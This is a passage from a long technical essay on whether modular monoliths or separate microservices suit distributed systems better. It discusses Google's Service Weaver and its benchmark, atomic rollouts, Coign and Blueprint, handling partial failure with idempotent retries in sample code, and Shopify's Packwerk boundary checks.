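Now suppose Billing runs elsewhere. The first time Orders calls `Get`, its proclet sends the manager a request, through the envelope, to start Billing. If Billing isn't running yet, the manager launches an envelope and a proclet on some machine. The new proclet registers, looks up what to host, and starts Billing. On a cloud platform this may involve launching a container, so Service Weaver's documentation recommends calling `Get` when the program starts and not while a customer is waiting. When Orders calls `Charge`, the stub sends its message to Billing's proclet without going through the manager, and the result comes back the same way.

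The developer writes the same lines for a local call and a remote one, but in a remote call `err` may mean that a machine has become unreachable. Ghemawat and colleagues accept that developers must still allow for failures and delays, although Waldo and colleagues would say that this concession undermines the approach. Modules must also work when several copies are running. If the manager starts a second copy of Stock during a busy hour, the two copies can't each keep their own count of the goods on the shelves in memory, so the count has to be in a database.

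### Releasing the modules together

Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and `Charge` needs to know the currency. With separate services, old and new versions would overlap for a while, so `Charge` would have to accept calls with and without a currency. With Service Weaver, the developers change `Charge` and the code that calls it, then redeploy the program. The runtime starts the complete new version alongside the old one and gradually directs more customers to it. All the calls a request triggers stay within the version that first received it.

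This is an atomic rollout. Companies often do this with a blue/green deployment, running two complete copies of a system and switching traffic between them. The drawbacks are that both versions need machines during the changeover, and that a one-line fix in Billing requires releasing the whole shop.

To show that mixing versions is dangerous, Ghemawat and colleagues cite a case study of "over 100 catastrophic failures" in eight widely used systems, two-thirds of which came from interactions between versions. The study covered only upgrade failures, so its figure doesn't apply to failures in general. For *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Zhang, Yang and colleagues searched the bug trackers of eight open-source systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS, for reports containing the word "upgrade". After discarding unrelated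 reports, they had 123 failures, and they traced 77 of them (63%) to incompatible versions. Only 82 of the 123 affected all or most users, so not all were catastrophic. Later in their paper, Ghemawat and colleagues correctly describe the result as a majority of update failures.

Incompatible versions must cause a much smaller share of failures in general. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, of which only 7 were upgrade failures. If 63% of those also came from incompatible versions, that would be about 2% of the sample. This figure is rough because it combines two different sets of bugs, and it understates the damage because upgrade failures affected all or most users in 67% of cases, against 24% for failures in general. Another study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that hardware or software upgrades played a part in 16% of 597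 publicly reported cloud outages.

An atomic rollout also can't prevent all failures between versions. Of the 77 cases, 60% involved incompatible stored data and 40% involved incompatible network messages. In one of the stored-data cases, a new version of Mesos, a cluster manager, needed an ID in every saved checkpoint. The old version hadn't written any, so every worker crashed. This would happen even if the two versions never exchanged a message. Atomic rollouts are aimed at the network failures, which make up about 31 cases, or a quarter of all 123 failures. The study covered storage and data-processing systems, not collections of business services, so that fraction may not apply to the shop.

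Ghemawat and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with stored data but leave open how to test for it, which researchers are still working on. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such bugs in storage systems, and six of the bugs it found could crash a whole cluster. A summary of that work, Chameleon's *UpFuzz*, mentions a 2025 Google Cloud outage that affected about 1.4 million users and resulted from a mismatch between two versions of a control service over the structure of policy data.

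Atomic rollouts are possible without Service Weaver. Vespa, a search platform, can replace modules while queries are running, and according to Vespa's *Container Components*, each query uses only the old modules or only the new ones. Restate, which runs long tasks for other programs, sends every retry of a request to the version the request started on.

### Where the savings in Google's test came from

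Ghemawat and colleagues tested their prototype with Online Boutique, an open-source web shop that Google wrote in several programming languages to demonstrate microservices. For a fair baseline, they first ported all eleven microservices to Go, keeping them separate and connected by gRPC, a widely used RPC system. They then ported the shop to their prototype, with each service as a module. A load generator sent 10,000 requests a second to each version, and both versions could add or remove copies according to the load. The table gives the results and the savings calculated from them. The median latency is the time within which half of the requests were answered.

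| | Processor cores | Median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: eleven services using gRPC | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Prototype, each module in its own process | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| Prototype, all modules in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |
| Saved without co-location | 50 cores (72% of the total saving) | 2.81 ms (55%) |
| Saved by adding co-location | 19 cores (28%) | 2.28 ms (45%) |

Ghemawat and colleagues attribute most of the saving without co-location to a more compact message format and a simpler way of sending messages. Formats such as Google's Protocol Buffers label each value with a number so that programs running different versions can identify it. In the prototype, sender and receiver always run the same version. Both use the same fixed order, with the customer first and the items second, so the message can contain only the values. This format is safe only because of atomic rollouts, so much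 of the saving of 50 cores comes from the rule about releases rather than from the placement of modules.

Measured as factors, co-location looks more important. The prototype without it needed 2.8 times fewer cores than the baseline, and co-location reduced the number by a further factor of 3.1. For latency, the factors are 2.1 and 7. (Together these give the "up to 15×" lower latency and "up to 9×" lower cost in the paper's abstract, rounded up from 14.4 and 8.7.)

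The split in savings also depends on the order of the steps. If the team had put all eleven modules into one process first, the message format would have saved nothing, because the modules would have had no messages left to send each other. An ordinary modular monolith in Go should therefore also manage with about 9 cores, without any special runtime. For a team willing to run everything in one process, the test is an argument for the monolith. The 28-core figure matters to a team that has to keep some modules apart, because it suggests that those modules can communicate using much less CPU than gRPC services do.

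The two prototype runs did not test whether a runtime places modules well. The researchers kept all the modules apart in one run and put them all in a single process in the other, and the paper reports no run in which the runtime chose the grouping. The single process did better on both measures, so the results also show no advantage to any other placement. To support automatic placement, a test would need a program that works best when partly split, or one whose best split changes with the load.

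The numbers have other limitations. They come from a single demonstration program, measured by the people who built the framework, and medians don't show how long the slowest requests took. The program may also exchange more messages than it needs to. *Accompanist* (2026), a paper on coordinating services, points out that Online Boutique's checkout fetches each item's price from the product catalogue in a separate call, because the catalogue can't return several at once. It then makes another call to convert each price's currency. A better interface would remove many of these calls wherever the modules ran. Most other requests in Online Boutique need only a few calls, so the checkout probably affects the number of cores more than the median latency.

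If 9 cores can do all the work, then 69 of the baseline's 78 cores, or 88%, were used for communication and its side effects. That share is high but not implausible: *Arcalís* (2026), which proposes hardware to speed up remote calls, cites an earlier finding that microservices spend 40–90% of their execution time on RPC processing. A program that does more computation in each module would have less to gain.

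### What Service Weaver left to developers

In *Service Weaver*, Johnson, Kharel and colleagues (2024) assessed the framework of the same name, which they had no part in developing. They checked it against ten things a cloud system usually needs, working mainly from its documentation and without building a program. They judged that it covered eight, including deployment, logging and communication between modules. It left security and resilience to developers.

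Resilience here means coping with calls that fail or take too long. Microservice developers often use a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing, or a fallback, such as charging for an order later. Johnson and colleagues found no ready-made support for either. They suggest this matters less because method calls inside one program rarely fail, but that is true only of modules in the same process. If Billing runs on another machine, the call crosses a network and can fail like any remote call. Johnson and colleagues also found no information on security.

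They also found that Service Weaver supported only Go, whereas a company can write each microservice in a different language. All modules went into one executable file, which could become awkward when several teams shared it. The framework also had no tool for converting existing microservices, so they thought it better suited to new systems.

Their description also shows that people still decided where modules ran in the released version of Service Weaver, though the framework made this easy to change. Developers listed the modules to put together in a configuration file, and Google's launch post likewise described placement as a simple configuration choice. The 2023 paper explains how a runtime could record which modules call each other most and use this to place them, but only as something the design makes possible.

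A runtime that decides where modules run would need more information than how often they call each other. The paper proposes that physical boundaries follow performance, which favours placing Orders and Billing together if they exchange many calls. But the shop's owners may want Orders to keep running when Billing crashes. Call counts don't show that requirement, so someone has to specify it.

### Why the project ended

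Service Weaver went into maintenance mode on 5 December 2024. According to the notice in its README, the introductory page of its code repository, users found the framework hard to adopt because they had to rewrite large parts of their existing applications, so it "did not see much direct use". The team planned to publish only critical fixes for six months, then freeze the repository permanently on 6 June 2025. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the repository, *ServiceWeaver/weaver*, reproduces the notice. It also records 4,813 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them, so the project had attracted far more attention than use.

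This is good evidence that companies with existing systems didn't want to do the work of switching. Even for its own test, Google had to port an eleven-service demonstration program twice, first to Go and then to the prototype. The companies most affected by the five complaints already had many services, so they had the most code to rewrite. A new project could have started with Service Weaver with little extra work, but a small new program usually runs well in one process, and its developers may see little need for a framework that can spread it over several.

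The end of the project is much weaker evidence about the idea itself. The team reported no problems with speed, correctness or atomic rollouts, but that is weak evidence too, because the framework had few users who could have run into any. Nobody appears to have published results from a large production system that would settle the matter.

Some of the rewriting does follow from the idea, though. Atomic rollouts and the lean message format work only if the runtime controls both ends of a call. A company that moved two of its thirty services into Service Weaver would get these benefits only for calls between those two, which makes gradual adoption unattractive. Ghemawat and colleagues expected that large organisations would still need several separately released programs, but hoped they would need fewer.

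### Coign's automatic split

Choosing a placement automatically doesn't always require developers to rewrite the program. In 1999, Hunt and Scott, in *The Coign Automatic Distributed Partitioning System*, described a tool that could divide an existing Windows program between two computers without access to its source code. It worked on programs built from COM components, which are pieces of compiled code that follow a Microsoft standard and call each other only through defined interfaces. Coign proceeded in five steps:

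1. It modified the program file so that Coign's own code loaded first and could intercept calls between components.
2. A user worked with the program in typical ways. Coign recorded the number of messages that components would exchange if they were on different machines, and the size of each. This slowed the program by up to 85%.
3. Coign fixed the position of some components. Those that used Windows' display functions had to stay on the user's computer, and those that used storage functions went to the server.
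4. It measured the network and converted the recorded traffic into communication times. The result was a graph with a component at each point and a time on each connection.
5. It looked for the division of the graph into two parts that cut through the smallest total time. When the program next ran, Coign created each component on the machine chosen for it, at a cost of less than 3% in speed.

Imagine the shop as a desktop program of this kind, with a window on the clerk's computer and a database on the server. In a typical hour, the window and Orders would spend 30 seconds communicating over the network if they were apart, Orders and Stock 50 seconds, Stock and the database 80, and Orders and the database 10. Only Orders and Stock can move, so there are four possible divisions:

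| On the clerk's computer | On the server | Time on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Orders, Stock, database | 30 seconds |
| Window, Orders | Stock, database | 50 + 10 = 60 seconds |
| Window, Orders, Stock | Database | 80 + 10 = 90 seconds |
| Window, Stock | Orders, database | 30 + 50 + 80 = 160 seconds |

Coign would place both modules on the server. Forty movable components could be divided between two machines in about a trillion ways, but the minimum-cut algorithm Coign used finds the best division without trying them all. For three or more machines the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method always finds the best answer quickly, so Hunt and Scott limited Coign to two.

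The example also shows why the result in Google's test was so one-sided. If nothing tied the window to one machine and the database to the other, the best division would put everything on a single machine and spend no time on the network. An algorithm that only minimises communication will always choose a monolith unless another requirement forces a split. Coign took that requirement from the functions each component used, but a cloud runtime would have to get it from memory limits, uneven load or the need to contain crashes.

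Hunt and Scott applied Coign to programs built from over 2 million lines of source code, including Microsoft's image editor PhotoDraw 2000. They didn't have to rewrite the programs because the developers had already divided them into components with enforced interfaces. Coign would have had no such components to distribute in a program as tangled as Shopify's was in 2016.

### Orleans and Blueprint

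Ghemawat and colleagues regard Microsoft's Orleans framework and Akka as the systems closest to their own. Both organise a program into actors, which are objects that keep their own state and communicate only by messages, and both separate the program's code from decisions about where it runs. Ghemawat and colleagues say neither offers atomic rollouts, so neither fully addresses the complaints about correctness, management, frozen interfaces and slow development. Although this is a competitor's assessment, it identifies the new part of Google's proposal, which was to combine location-independent modules, an existing idea, with atomic rollouts.

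*Blueprint* (Anand, Garg and colleagues, 2023) also separates code from deployment, but to help researchers try out many designs for the same application. A user writes the application's logic in Go, called the workflow, and a separate wiring file of a few dozen lines. The wiring file specifies which modules share a process or a container, which RPC system connects them, which database they use, and whether a module has several copies. A compiler combines the workflow and the wiring file into a runnable system.

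In this workflow, a module may call other modules but may not create them. It receives them from outside when it starts, so the compiler can pass it either the real module or a stand-in that makes remote calls. If the wiring file puts Orders and Billing in different containers but gives Billing no way to receive remote calls, the compiler reports an error.

Anand and colleagues used Blueprint to turn two benchmark applications, a hotel booking site and a social network, into single-process programs by changing only 5–10 lines of wiring. The single-process versions outperformed the ones divided into services. All the services ran on one machine in these tests, so the gain came from avoiding the work of handling messages rather than from shorter network distances. These tests support the direction of Google's result with two more applications, and the people who ran them didn't build Service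 Weaver.

Anand and colleagues criticise Service Weaver for varying only the deployment. Their Blueprint offers more choices, but they designed it for experiments and leave open whether it suits production systems. Its single wiring file for the whole application fits badly with independent teams that each run their own services. Its common interface to every database or cache also rules out special features of particular products. When the team let the social network use operations specific to the Redis cache, its throughput rose by 33%. Blueprint, too, requires existing applications to be rewritten. They rewrote five, including a train-ticket system that shrank from over 54,000 lines to fewer than 10,000.

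### Work since 2025

More recent research has taken up parts of Google's proposal, often starting from separately deployed code so that developers needn't rewrite it. *Provuse* (2026) applies co-location to serverless computing, where developers upload individual functions and a cloud platform runs them on demand. While the system is in use, the platform merges the files of several functions into one container, and a handler then passes calls to the right function locally. Developers still see separate functions. The platform can merge them because it already controls how it packages and starts every function, control that Service Weaver could get only by asking developers to adopt its libraries. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes a project that similarly combines existing services into a few host programs, but by hand.

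Other researchers help people decide before they split anything. *Fast and Efficient What-If Analyses of Invocation Overhead and Transactional Boundaries* (2025) uses a model of the program in which each connection between modules is either local or remote. Changing a connection to remote adds an estimated delay to every call made over it. The model also shows where the program would lose an ordinary transaction, which is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. In the shop, taking a payment and recording the order might be one transaction as long as Orders and Billing share a process and a database. If they separate, the payment could go through without the order being recorded. A runtime that moved Billing purely to balance the load would have to account for this.

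*Grouper* (2026) reduces the overhead of calls between services while keeping the services separate. It is designed for very fast services on shared machines, where a central allocator normally has to assign a processor core for each call. Grouper lets services that trust each other hand over a core directly, so the allocator's work no longer grows with the number of calls each request triggers. Each service keeps its own memory, failure domain and release cycle.

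## The case for separate services

Putting services back into one process, as much of the recent research does, gives up some of the benefits developers wanted from separating them. *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014), an article that most later accounts build on, describes those benefits. It defines a component as a piece of software that a team can replace or upgrade separately from the rest of the program. A library linked into a larger program doesn't fully qualify, because changing it means redeploying the program.

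### What a separate service offers

The main attraction of separate services is that each team can release changes without coordinating with the others. Newman's *Building Microservices, 2nd Edition* defines independent deployability as changing one microservice and releasing the change to users "without having to deploy any other microservices". If tax rates change on a Friday, the shop's Billing team can release its update that day, even if the Stock team is halfway through a rewrite.

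This works only if the interface stays stable and new versions keep working for existing callers, as Newman says in *Hiding the Lead*. Lewis and Fowler also accept that some changes will need coordination. They recommend making each service tolerant of changes in the services it uses, and describe contracts in which callers write down what they rely on. The Orders developers, for example, could write their needs as tests, which Billing's build would run before every release. If a team keeps having to change two services together, Lewis and Fowler advise merging them.

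Separate services can also scale separately. A busy monolith needs more copies of the whole program, even when the extra traffic affects only a few modules. Dragoni and colleagues add that modules often need different hardware. One may need a lot of memory and another a lot of processing power, so a machine that runs both is a compromise.

Lewis and Fowler treat the separate failure of services more as an obligation than a benefit. Any call to another service can fail, so the caller has to handle that failure, and they call this extra complexity a disadvantage compared with a monolith. Netflix deliberately shut down services, and even whole data centres, during working hours to see whether the rest kept running.

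A team that owns a service can also choose its language and database. Lewis and Fowler suggest Node.js for a simple reports page and C++ for a component that has to respond almost in real time. For some years the choice was narrower in practice because, as Jamshidi and colleagues explain, services came to depend on shared libraries for finding each other and handling failed calls. Rewriting these libraries for another language was a lot of work, so developers often had to use a language that already had them. Sidecars, helper processes that run beside each service and handle its communication, later removed much of this restriction.

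The last benefit is that separate services make it harder for a hurried programmer to bypass a component's interface. Lewis and Fowler complained that most languages had no good way to declare a published interface, so often only "documentation and discipline" stopped developers from using a component's internals. Services don't share memory, which rules out most such shortcuts. Lewis and Fowler had seen good teams build modular monoliths that decayed over the years, and they reported a common belief that services would decay less. In 2014 there were too few old microservice systems to tell whether this was true, and they suspected that a poor team would make a mess of either design.

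### Which benefits need a physical boundary

Some of these benefits depend on where the code runs, while others depend only on how developers have divided it.

| Benefit | What it requires | How far one process can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without coordination | Separately deployed parts with stable interfaces | Only with a framework that can replace modules in a running program, such as Vespa |
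| Separate scaling | Separate processes | The company can add copies, but each contains every module |
| Separate failure | Separate processes, and callers that can manage without the failed part | Not at all if the process crashes |
| Free choice of language | Usually separate processes | To some extent, since some languages can run together |
| An interface that nobody can bypass | Separate memory and separate data | Tools stop most shortcuts, but not a determined developer |
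| Teams organised by area of business | A logical boundary | Fully |

Lewis and Fowler agree about the last row. They urge teams that build large monoliths to divide them along business lines too, but they think the more explicit separation between services makes those divisions easier to maintain.

Their complaint about published interfaces is somewhat weaker now that Java's module system and Packwerk, which came three and six years after their article, let a team declare an interface and check it inside one program. The remaining argument is the protection that separate memory gives, but this doesn't require a network. Waldo and colleagues describe a middle ground in which modules run in separate processes on the same machine. This gives a "forced and guaranteed separation" between a module's interface and its internals, while a single operating system still manages all the processes and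 can detect when one dies. Orders could then detect that Stock had crashed, although it might still have to look up whether Stock had finished its last task.

Independent release is therefore the benefit that most clearly sets microservices apart. Newman seems to agree. InfoQ's summary of an interview with him describes microservices as a form of modular architecture whose key feature is independent deployability, achieved through information hiding. By that account, a team has to get the logical boundaries right first, or it ends up with a distributed monolith.

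### Why the split may not be able to wait

Waldo and colleagues argue that local and remote calls differ in latency, memory access, concurrency and partial failure. Because of these differences, they reject three assumptions behind the plan to run a well-divided program as one process and split it into services when the need arises: that an application has one natural design wherever its parts run, that developers can leave failure and performance until after the first design, and that an interface doesn't depend on where its callers are.

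Latency affects how an interface should be designed. Suppose a page of the shop lists 40 items and calls `available(item)` for each. In one process, the delay is too short to notice. If Stock is on another machine and each call takes a millisecond, the page spends 40 milliseconds waiting, so Stock needs a procedure that accepts the whole list. Lewis and Fowler likewise warn that "a good in-process interface is usually not a good service interface". Waldo and colleagues concede, however, that if delay were the only difference, it might eventually be hidden by faster hardware and tools that place objects that communicate often on the same machine. Coign and Service Weaver are tools of roughly that kind.

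Concurrency means that several calls may arrive at once, in an order that no single caller controls. Two customers might each see that the last mug is available before either buys it. Waldo and colleagues argue that a program with several threads (streams of instructions running side by side) is still easier to manage than a distributed one, because its developers can control the order of calls and one operating system can help. This advantage matters less for a modern web application, because a monolith that runs as many copies, as Shopify's does, already has to rely on the database to prevent both customers from buying the last mug.

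Partial failure is harder to dismiss.

### A reservation that times out

Suppose Stock gains a procedure `reserve(item)`, which takes one unit off the count and sets it aside for an order. When Orders calls it within a single process, the call returns either "reserved" or "sold out". If Stock's code fails, Orders receives an error. If the process crashes, Orders and Stock stop together, and if they were saving their changes in one database transaction, the database undoes the changes from both.

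Now Stock runs on another machine. Orders sends its request and hears nothing for half a second. Any of these things may have happened:

- The request got lost on the way, so Stock has reserved nothing.
- Stock crashed before it saved the reservation.
- Stock saved the reservation, but then it crashed or its reply got lost.
- Stock is slow and will make the reservation after Orders has stopped waiting.

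Orders can't distinguish these cases. Waldo and colleagues point out that a broken network link looks the same as a broken processor at the other end, and that no central authority can determine which has failed. *Microservices Aren’t Magic*, a guide to timeouts from the software consultancy 8th Light, warns that assuming success and assuming failure both lead to bugs. If Orders assumes success, the shop may sell a mug it doesn't have, and if it assumes failure, a mug may stay reserved with no buyer.

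Retrying the call doesn't work either. Suppose there was one mug left, and Stock reserved it but the reply got lost. The second call finds no mugs available, so Orders rejects the order even though Stock has already reserved a mug for that customer. If there were three mugs, the second call would succeed, and Stock would reserve two for a customer who wanted one.

Libraries for remote calls can't remove this uncertainty. Slides from a University of Washington course compare two common policies. An error means that the procedure may have run, perhaps several times, if the library keeps resending a request until it gets an answer, or perhaps once if the library runs each request at most once, as Go's does. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide*, which documents a system that resends requests, therefore says that remote procedures should be idempotent, meaning that they return the same result however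 often a client calls them. `reserve` isn't idempotent, and to make it so, the developers need a way to recognise a repeated request.

Here is the call in Orders, before and after the split:

```python
# Stock in the same process
result = stock.reserve("mug")

# Stock on another machine
request_id = new_id()
save_with_order(order, request_id)
result = "unknown"
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        result = stock.reserve("mug", request_id, timeout=0.5)
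        break
    except Timeout:
        sleep(0.1 * 2 ** attempt)
```

The remote version adds a deadline of half a second, up to two retries with a growing pause between them, and a request identifier that stays the same for every attempt. Orders saves the identifier before the first call, so that it can ask again even if it crashes in the meantime. Stock has to change too:

```python
def reserve(item, request_id):
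    with database.transaction():
        earlier = find_result(request_id)
        if earlier:
            return earlier
        result = take_one(item)
        save_result(request_id, result)
        return result
```

When a retry arrives, Stock finds the saved result and returns it without changing the count. Stock updates the count and saves the result in one transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. The database must also reject duplicate identifiers, because a slow first request and its retry may run at the same time.

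If all three attempts time out, `result` is still "unknown", and the shop needs a policy for such orders. It might tell the customer that the order is being checked, then query Stock again later. It might also cancel the reservation, but the cancellation could reach Stock before the delayed reservation request, so Stock would have to store cancelled identifiers. Lewis and Fowler say that microservice teams generally accept some temporary inconsistency and correct mistakes afterwards, as many businesses already do. They consider this worthwhile as long as fixing the mistakes costs less than the sales that stricter consistency would lose.

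Newer platforms can do the retrying, but developers still have to design the interface for it. According to AWS's documentation, its software for workflows that resume after an interruption runs an interrupted step again by default. But the code inside the step "must be safe to run more than once", and one way to ensure this is to call only services that accept an idempotency key, another name for the request identifier.

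The local call needed no deadline, retry or identifier, but a monolith can still need them for remote calls. A customer's browser may send an order twice, and if the database runs on another machine, the connection can break just as a transaction is finishing. A monolith has remote calls in a few places like these, and separate services add them wherever modules call each other.

### A basket that arrives as a copy

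The difference in memory access can change a result without causing any error. Suppose Stock also has a procedure that reserves a whole basket and removes whatever has sold out:

```python
# In Stock
def reserve_all(basket):
    for line in list(basket):
        if reserve(line.item) == "sold out":
            basket.remove(line)

# In Orders
stock.reserve_all(basket)
billing.charge(customer, basket)
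```

This example uses the original `reserve` for brevity. A customer's basket contains a mug for $8 and a lamp for $30, and the lamp has sold out. When the modules run in one process, Orders passes Stock a reference to the basket's location in memory. Stock removes the lamp from the same list that Orders is using, so Billing charges $8.

If Stock runs in a separate process, the stub sends it a copy of the basket. Stock removes the lamp from the copy, but the list in Orders still contains both items, so Billing charges $38 for a mug. Every call succeeds, and tests that run the shop as one process all pass.

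The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. `reserve_all` should return the list of items it reserved, and Orders should charge for those. This version works in both settings. Waldo and colleagues see two safe choices. Either the system controls all access to memory, so that a reference works everywhere, or the programmer knows which calls are remote. They consider it dangerous to promise that local and remote calls are identical without enforcing it. Google promises that a Service Weaver program behaves the same on a laptop and in the cloud. For code like `reserve_all`, that can be true only if the runtime copies the basket even for local calls, or if developers never modify what they receive.

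### How costly it is to decide later

Waldo and colleagues base their case for deciding early on interfaces, and they illustrate it with an invented story. A programmer buys a component that queues work. The program crashes whenever a call to the queue times out, so the programmer adds retries, and then some jobs run more than once. The vendor can't filter out the duplicates, because two identical requests may both be genuine. Request identifiers would solve the problem, but the interface is a standard that the vendor isn't free to change.

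Waldo and colleagues give a real example from their own company, Sun. NFS lets programs use files on another machine with the same commands they use for local files. Programs expected those commands to fail only in rare disasters. Administrators could choose how NFS handled network failures. It could report them to the program, which might then corrupt its files, or it could wait until the server came back, in which case one crashed server could freeze many workstations. Waldo and colleagues blame the interface, which came from a setting where partial failure was impossible.

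"A Note on Distributed Computing" also calls NFS "arguably the most successful distributed application" produced up to then. That success is awkward for the paper's claim that systems ignoring the difference between local and distributed computing are "doomed to failure". The paper's answer is that NFS worked only for fairly small groups of machines in one place, with an administrator to sort out the failures.

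The shop is in a better position than the queue's vendor or Sun, because its developers control every caller. While everything is still one program, they can add `request_id` to `reserve` and update all the calls in a single change. It takes longer to decide, for each call, what the shop should do when the result is unknown, and some of those decisions are the owners' to make. So a late split takes more work than moving a few folders, and a tool can't do all of it, but this doesn't mean a team has to split at the start.

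Lewis and Fowler themselves find it reasonable to begin with a modular monolith and split it once it becomes a problem, apart from their worry about interfaces. Like Shopify and Gusto, they warn that an early split makes misplaced boundaries harder to fix. Waldo and colleagues suggest giving an object two interfaces that share one implementation if some callers need it locally and others remotely. This helps with both risks, because the shop could keep its simple interfaces for most modules and prepare a remote one only for a module that looks likely to become a separate service.

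### Service Weaver's critics and its developers' reply

Waldo and colleagues identified two ways to make local and remote calls look the same. Developers can write every call as if it were local, which makes the system fragile, or as if it were remote, which makes local programming as hard as distributed programming. Service Weaver's critics said it had both problems.

In CodeOpinion's *Google Service Weaver is a Bad idea*, Comartin welcomes the distinction between logical and physical boundaries but thinks the framework treats symptoms. He says developers must treat every call as remote, "even though it looks like a local method call", because they have to handle possible network errors, and that database changes still cause versioning problems. He thinks the underlying problem is coupling, particularly that Orders can't continue until Stock responds. He would often have Orders put a message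 in a queue and carry on, with Stock processing it later.

A queue lets Orders accept purchases while Stock is down, but the shop then has to accept an order before it knows whether it has the goods. A message can still arrive twice, as in Waldo and colleagues' story, so the shop still needs the request identifier. Comartin's page carries a sponsor's advertisement for a product that helps developers use message queues.

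Demirbas, who reviews research on distributed systems, raised different objections in a 2023 blog post on the paper by Ghemawat and colleagues. He noted that the paper doesn't address Waldo and colleagues' note, and asked what happens to the blast radius (how much of the system one fault takes down) when the runtime puts everything together. He asked the same about bursts of traffic and about metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone, for instance because clients keep retrying. He doubted that companies could easily coordinate atomic rollouts across regions. He also thought the paper overlooked a social benefit of microservices, which is that giving each small team its own service reduces the need for communication between teams.

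His sharpest complaint was about Google's test. Online Boutique has about 10,000 lines of code, and he asked why anyone would divide so small a program into 11 services. That is a fair criticism of the baseline, but it supports a monolith more than it supports separate services. A reader replied under the post that Service Weaver lets its users choose where each module runs, so a company worried about a crash spreading can run modules separately. This answers the objection about crashes, but only if someone chooses to separate the modules.

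Before Demirbas's post appeared, the project had responded to the more general charge that it was repeating an old mistake. CORBA, a 1990s standard for calling objects on other machines, also made remote calls look local, and many people believe it failed for that reason. In *CORBA vs. the Fallacies of Distributed Computing*, Whittaker (2023) instead blames its complicated interfaces, unencrypted traffic and lack of support for versions. He also argues that developers learn little from how a call looks. A database query reads the same whether the data is on the developer's laptop or spread around the world, and a remote call is usually inside another function, whose callers don't see it.

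Like Ghemawat and colleagues, Whittaker then concedes the main point, that remote calls in Service Weaver look like local ones but don't act like them. He calls dealing with failures and delays "a burden on the programmer". He says this agrees with Waldo and colleagues, who didn't object to convenient notation, and that the team was working on tests that would inject delays and failures automatically. Service Weaver defines an error, `ErrRetriable`, to indicate that a failed call may succeed if repeated, but developers must work out whether repeating it would reserve a second mug.

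After this concession, the two sides agree that any call that might be remote needs a plan for failure. They disagree about how many calls should be treated as possibly remote. Under Service Weaver's approach, developers prepare every call between modules for failure, so that the runtime can move any module. Waldo and colleagues would have developers decide which objects are remote and prepare only the calls to those objects. For the shop, Service Weaver's approach means designing for timeouts between modules that may always run in the same process.

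### The two services Shopify keeps apart

Shopify says it moves part of its main program into a separate service only "for good reasons", because doing so makes the whole system considerably more complex. It gives two examples.

Storefront rendering produces the pages that shoppers see. It handles far more traffic than most of the program, and Shopify wanted to scale and distribute it separately from the interface that merchants use to manage their shops. It also only reads data, which avoids most of the trouble in the mug example. If a request for a product page times out, the browser can ask again without duplicating anything. A read-only module under heavy load is thus about the best candidate for a split, since the company gains a lot and has few uncertain outcomes to handle.

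Shopify keeps card storage separate for a different reason. It doesn't want sensitive data to pass through other parts of the system. Golang Weekly's *A Quick Introduction to Service Weaver* also lists "separate security domains" among the benefits of splitting a program. A logical boundary isn't enough for this. Packwerk can stop a colleague from referring to the wrong class, but an attacker who takes control of a process can read whatever is in its memory, whichever module put it there. If the card numbers are in another process with its own database account, the attacker also has to get past that service's interface.

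In both examples, Shopify's reason was the module's load or the sensitivity of its data, which rules about the code could not address, rather than release schedules or programming languages. The company also prepares for later splits by building components as Rails engines, which are small applications that can run inside a larger one. It says that an engine "is easily transformed into a standalone application". That is probably true of the packaging, but an engine that other components call with half-filled baskets would still need new interfaces before it could run separately.

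## Whether boundaries hold when no network stands between modules

Developers can check whether a module is independent without moving it to another machine. In an isolation test, they load and test the module with only its declared dependencies. Teams often call a module separate long before they have run this test. The table uses the shop's Stock module, which should depend on no other module, to show three stages a boundary can reach.

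| Boundary | What the shop's developers have done | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | They have put Stock's code in one folder and written down that it uses no other module. | Any file in the folder may use Orders or Billing anyway. |
| Checked | They run Packwerk on every change and reject new references from Stock to other packages. | Old violations remain in the todo file, and Packwerk misses some kinds of dependency. |
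| Isolation-tested | On every change, they load Stock without Orders and Billing and run its tests. | Stock may rely on something that no test exercises. |

At Shopify, far fewer components have had their boundaries checked than have been defined, and fewer still can be tested in isolation. In September 2024, its main program had a little over 40 top-level components, according to *The Myth of the Modular Monolith*, a conference keynote by Uchitelle (2024), a Shopify engineer and member of the Rails core team. Packwerk checked about a third of the components in 2020. By the time of the keynote, Shopify could run the tests of only one component in isolation.

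### Why Shopify removed the privacy check

In version 3.0, Shopify removed Packwerk's privacy check and kept the dependency check. It explained the decision in its 2024 retrospective.

One practical reason was that developers had to put public classes in a folder called `app/public`, although Rails groups the contents of `app` by technical role. They weren't sure where a public controller (a class that handles web requests) should go, so they created a second set of folders for controllers and background jobs inside the public one. Everything in `app/public` counted as part of the package's interface, so Shopify ended up with a large amount of public code that nobody had documented or meant to make public.

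The other reason was that the privacy check distracted developers from dependencies. Marking a class as public is easier than working out which way a dependency should point, so they concentrated on their interfaces. If Stock calls `Orders::Api.release(item)`, the privacy check passes because the class is public, even though Stock shouldn't be using Orders at all. Philip Müller, Packwerk's original author, said that "privacy is sugar", meaning that it appeals to everyone but may not be good for them.

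Shopify's complaints were about a folder convention and about developers who used one check and neglected the other, so they don't show that hiding a module's internals is a mistake. A team can run both checks, because the privacy check is still available as an add-on. But an interface doesn't make a module independent if the module depends on much of the program.

### Packages named after parts of the business

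Packwerk enforces whatever dependency graph developers give it, including a bad one. Shopify had sorted its files into areas of commerce, such as delivery, merchandising and checkouts. When it ran Packwerk, every component got a todo file with an enormous list of violations, and these lists grew with each new feature. Developers could fix some, but the fixes often felt unnatural and made the code more complicated.

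At Shopify, for example, developers had put a class called "shop billing settings" in a billing package because of its name. But the class also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program has to check whenever it handles a request to a shop. As a result, code that had nothing to do with billing depended on the billing package. Rewriting that code wouldn't have helped, because it needed the information. Shopify ignored the name and moved the class to the base of the dependency graph, where any controller could use it.

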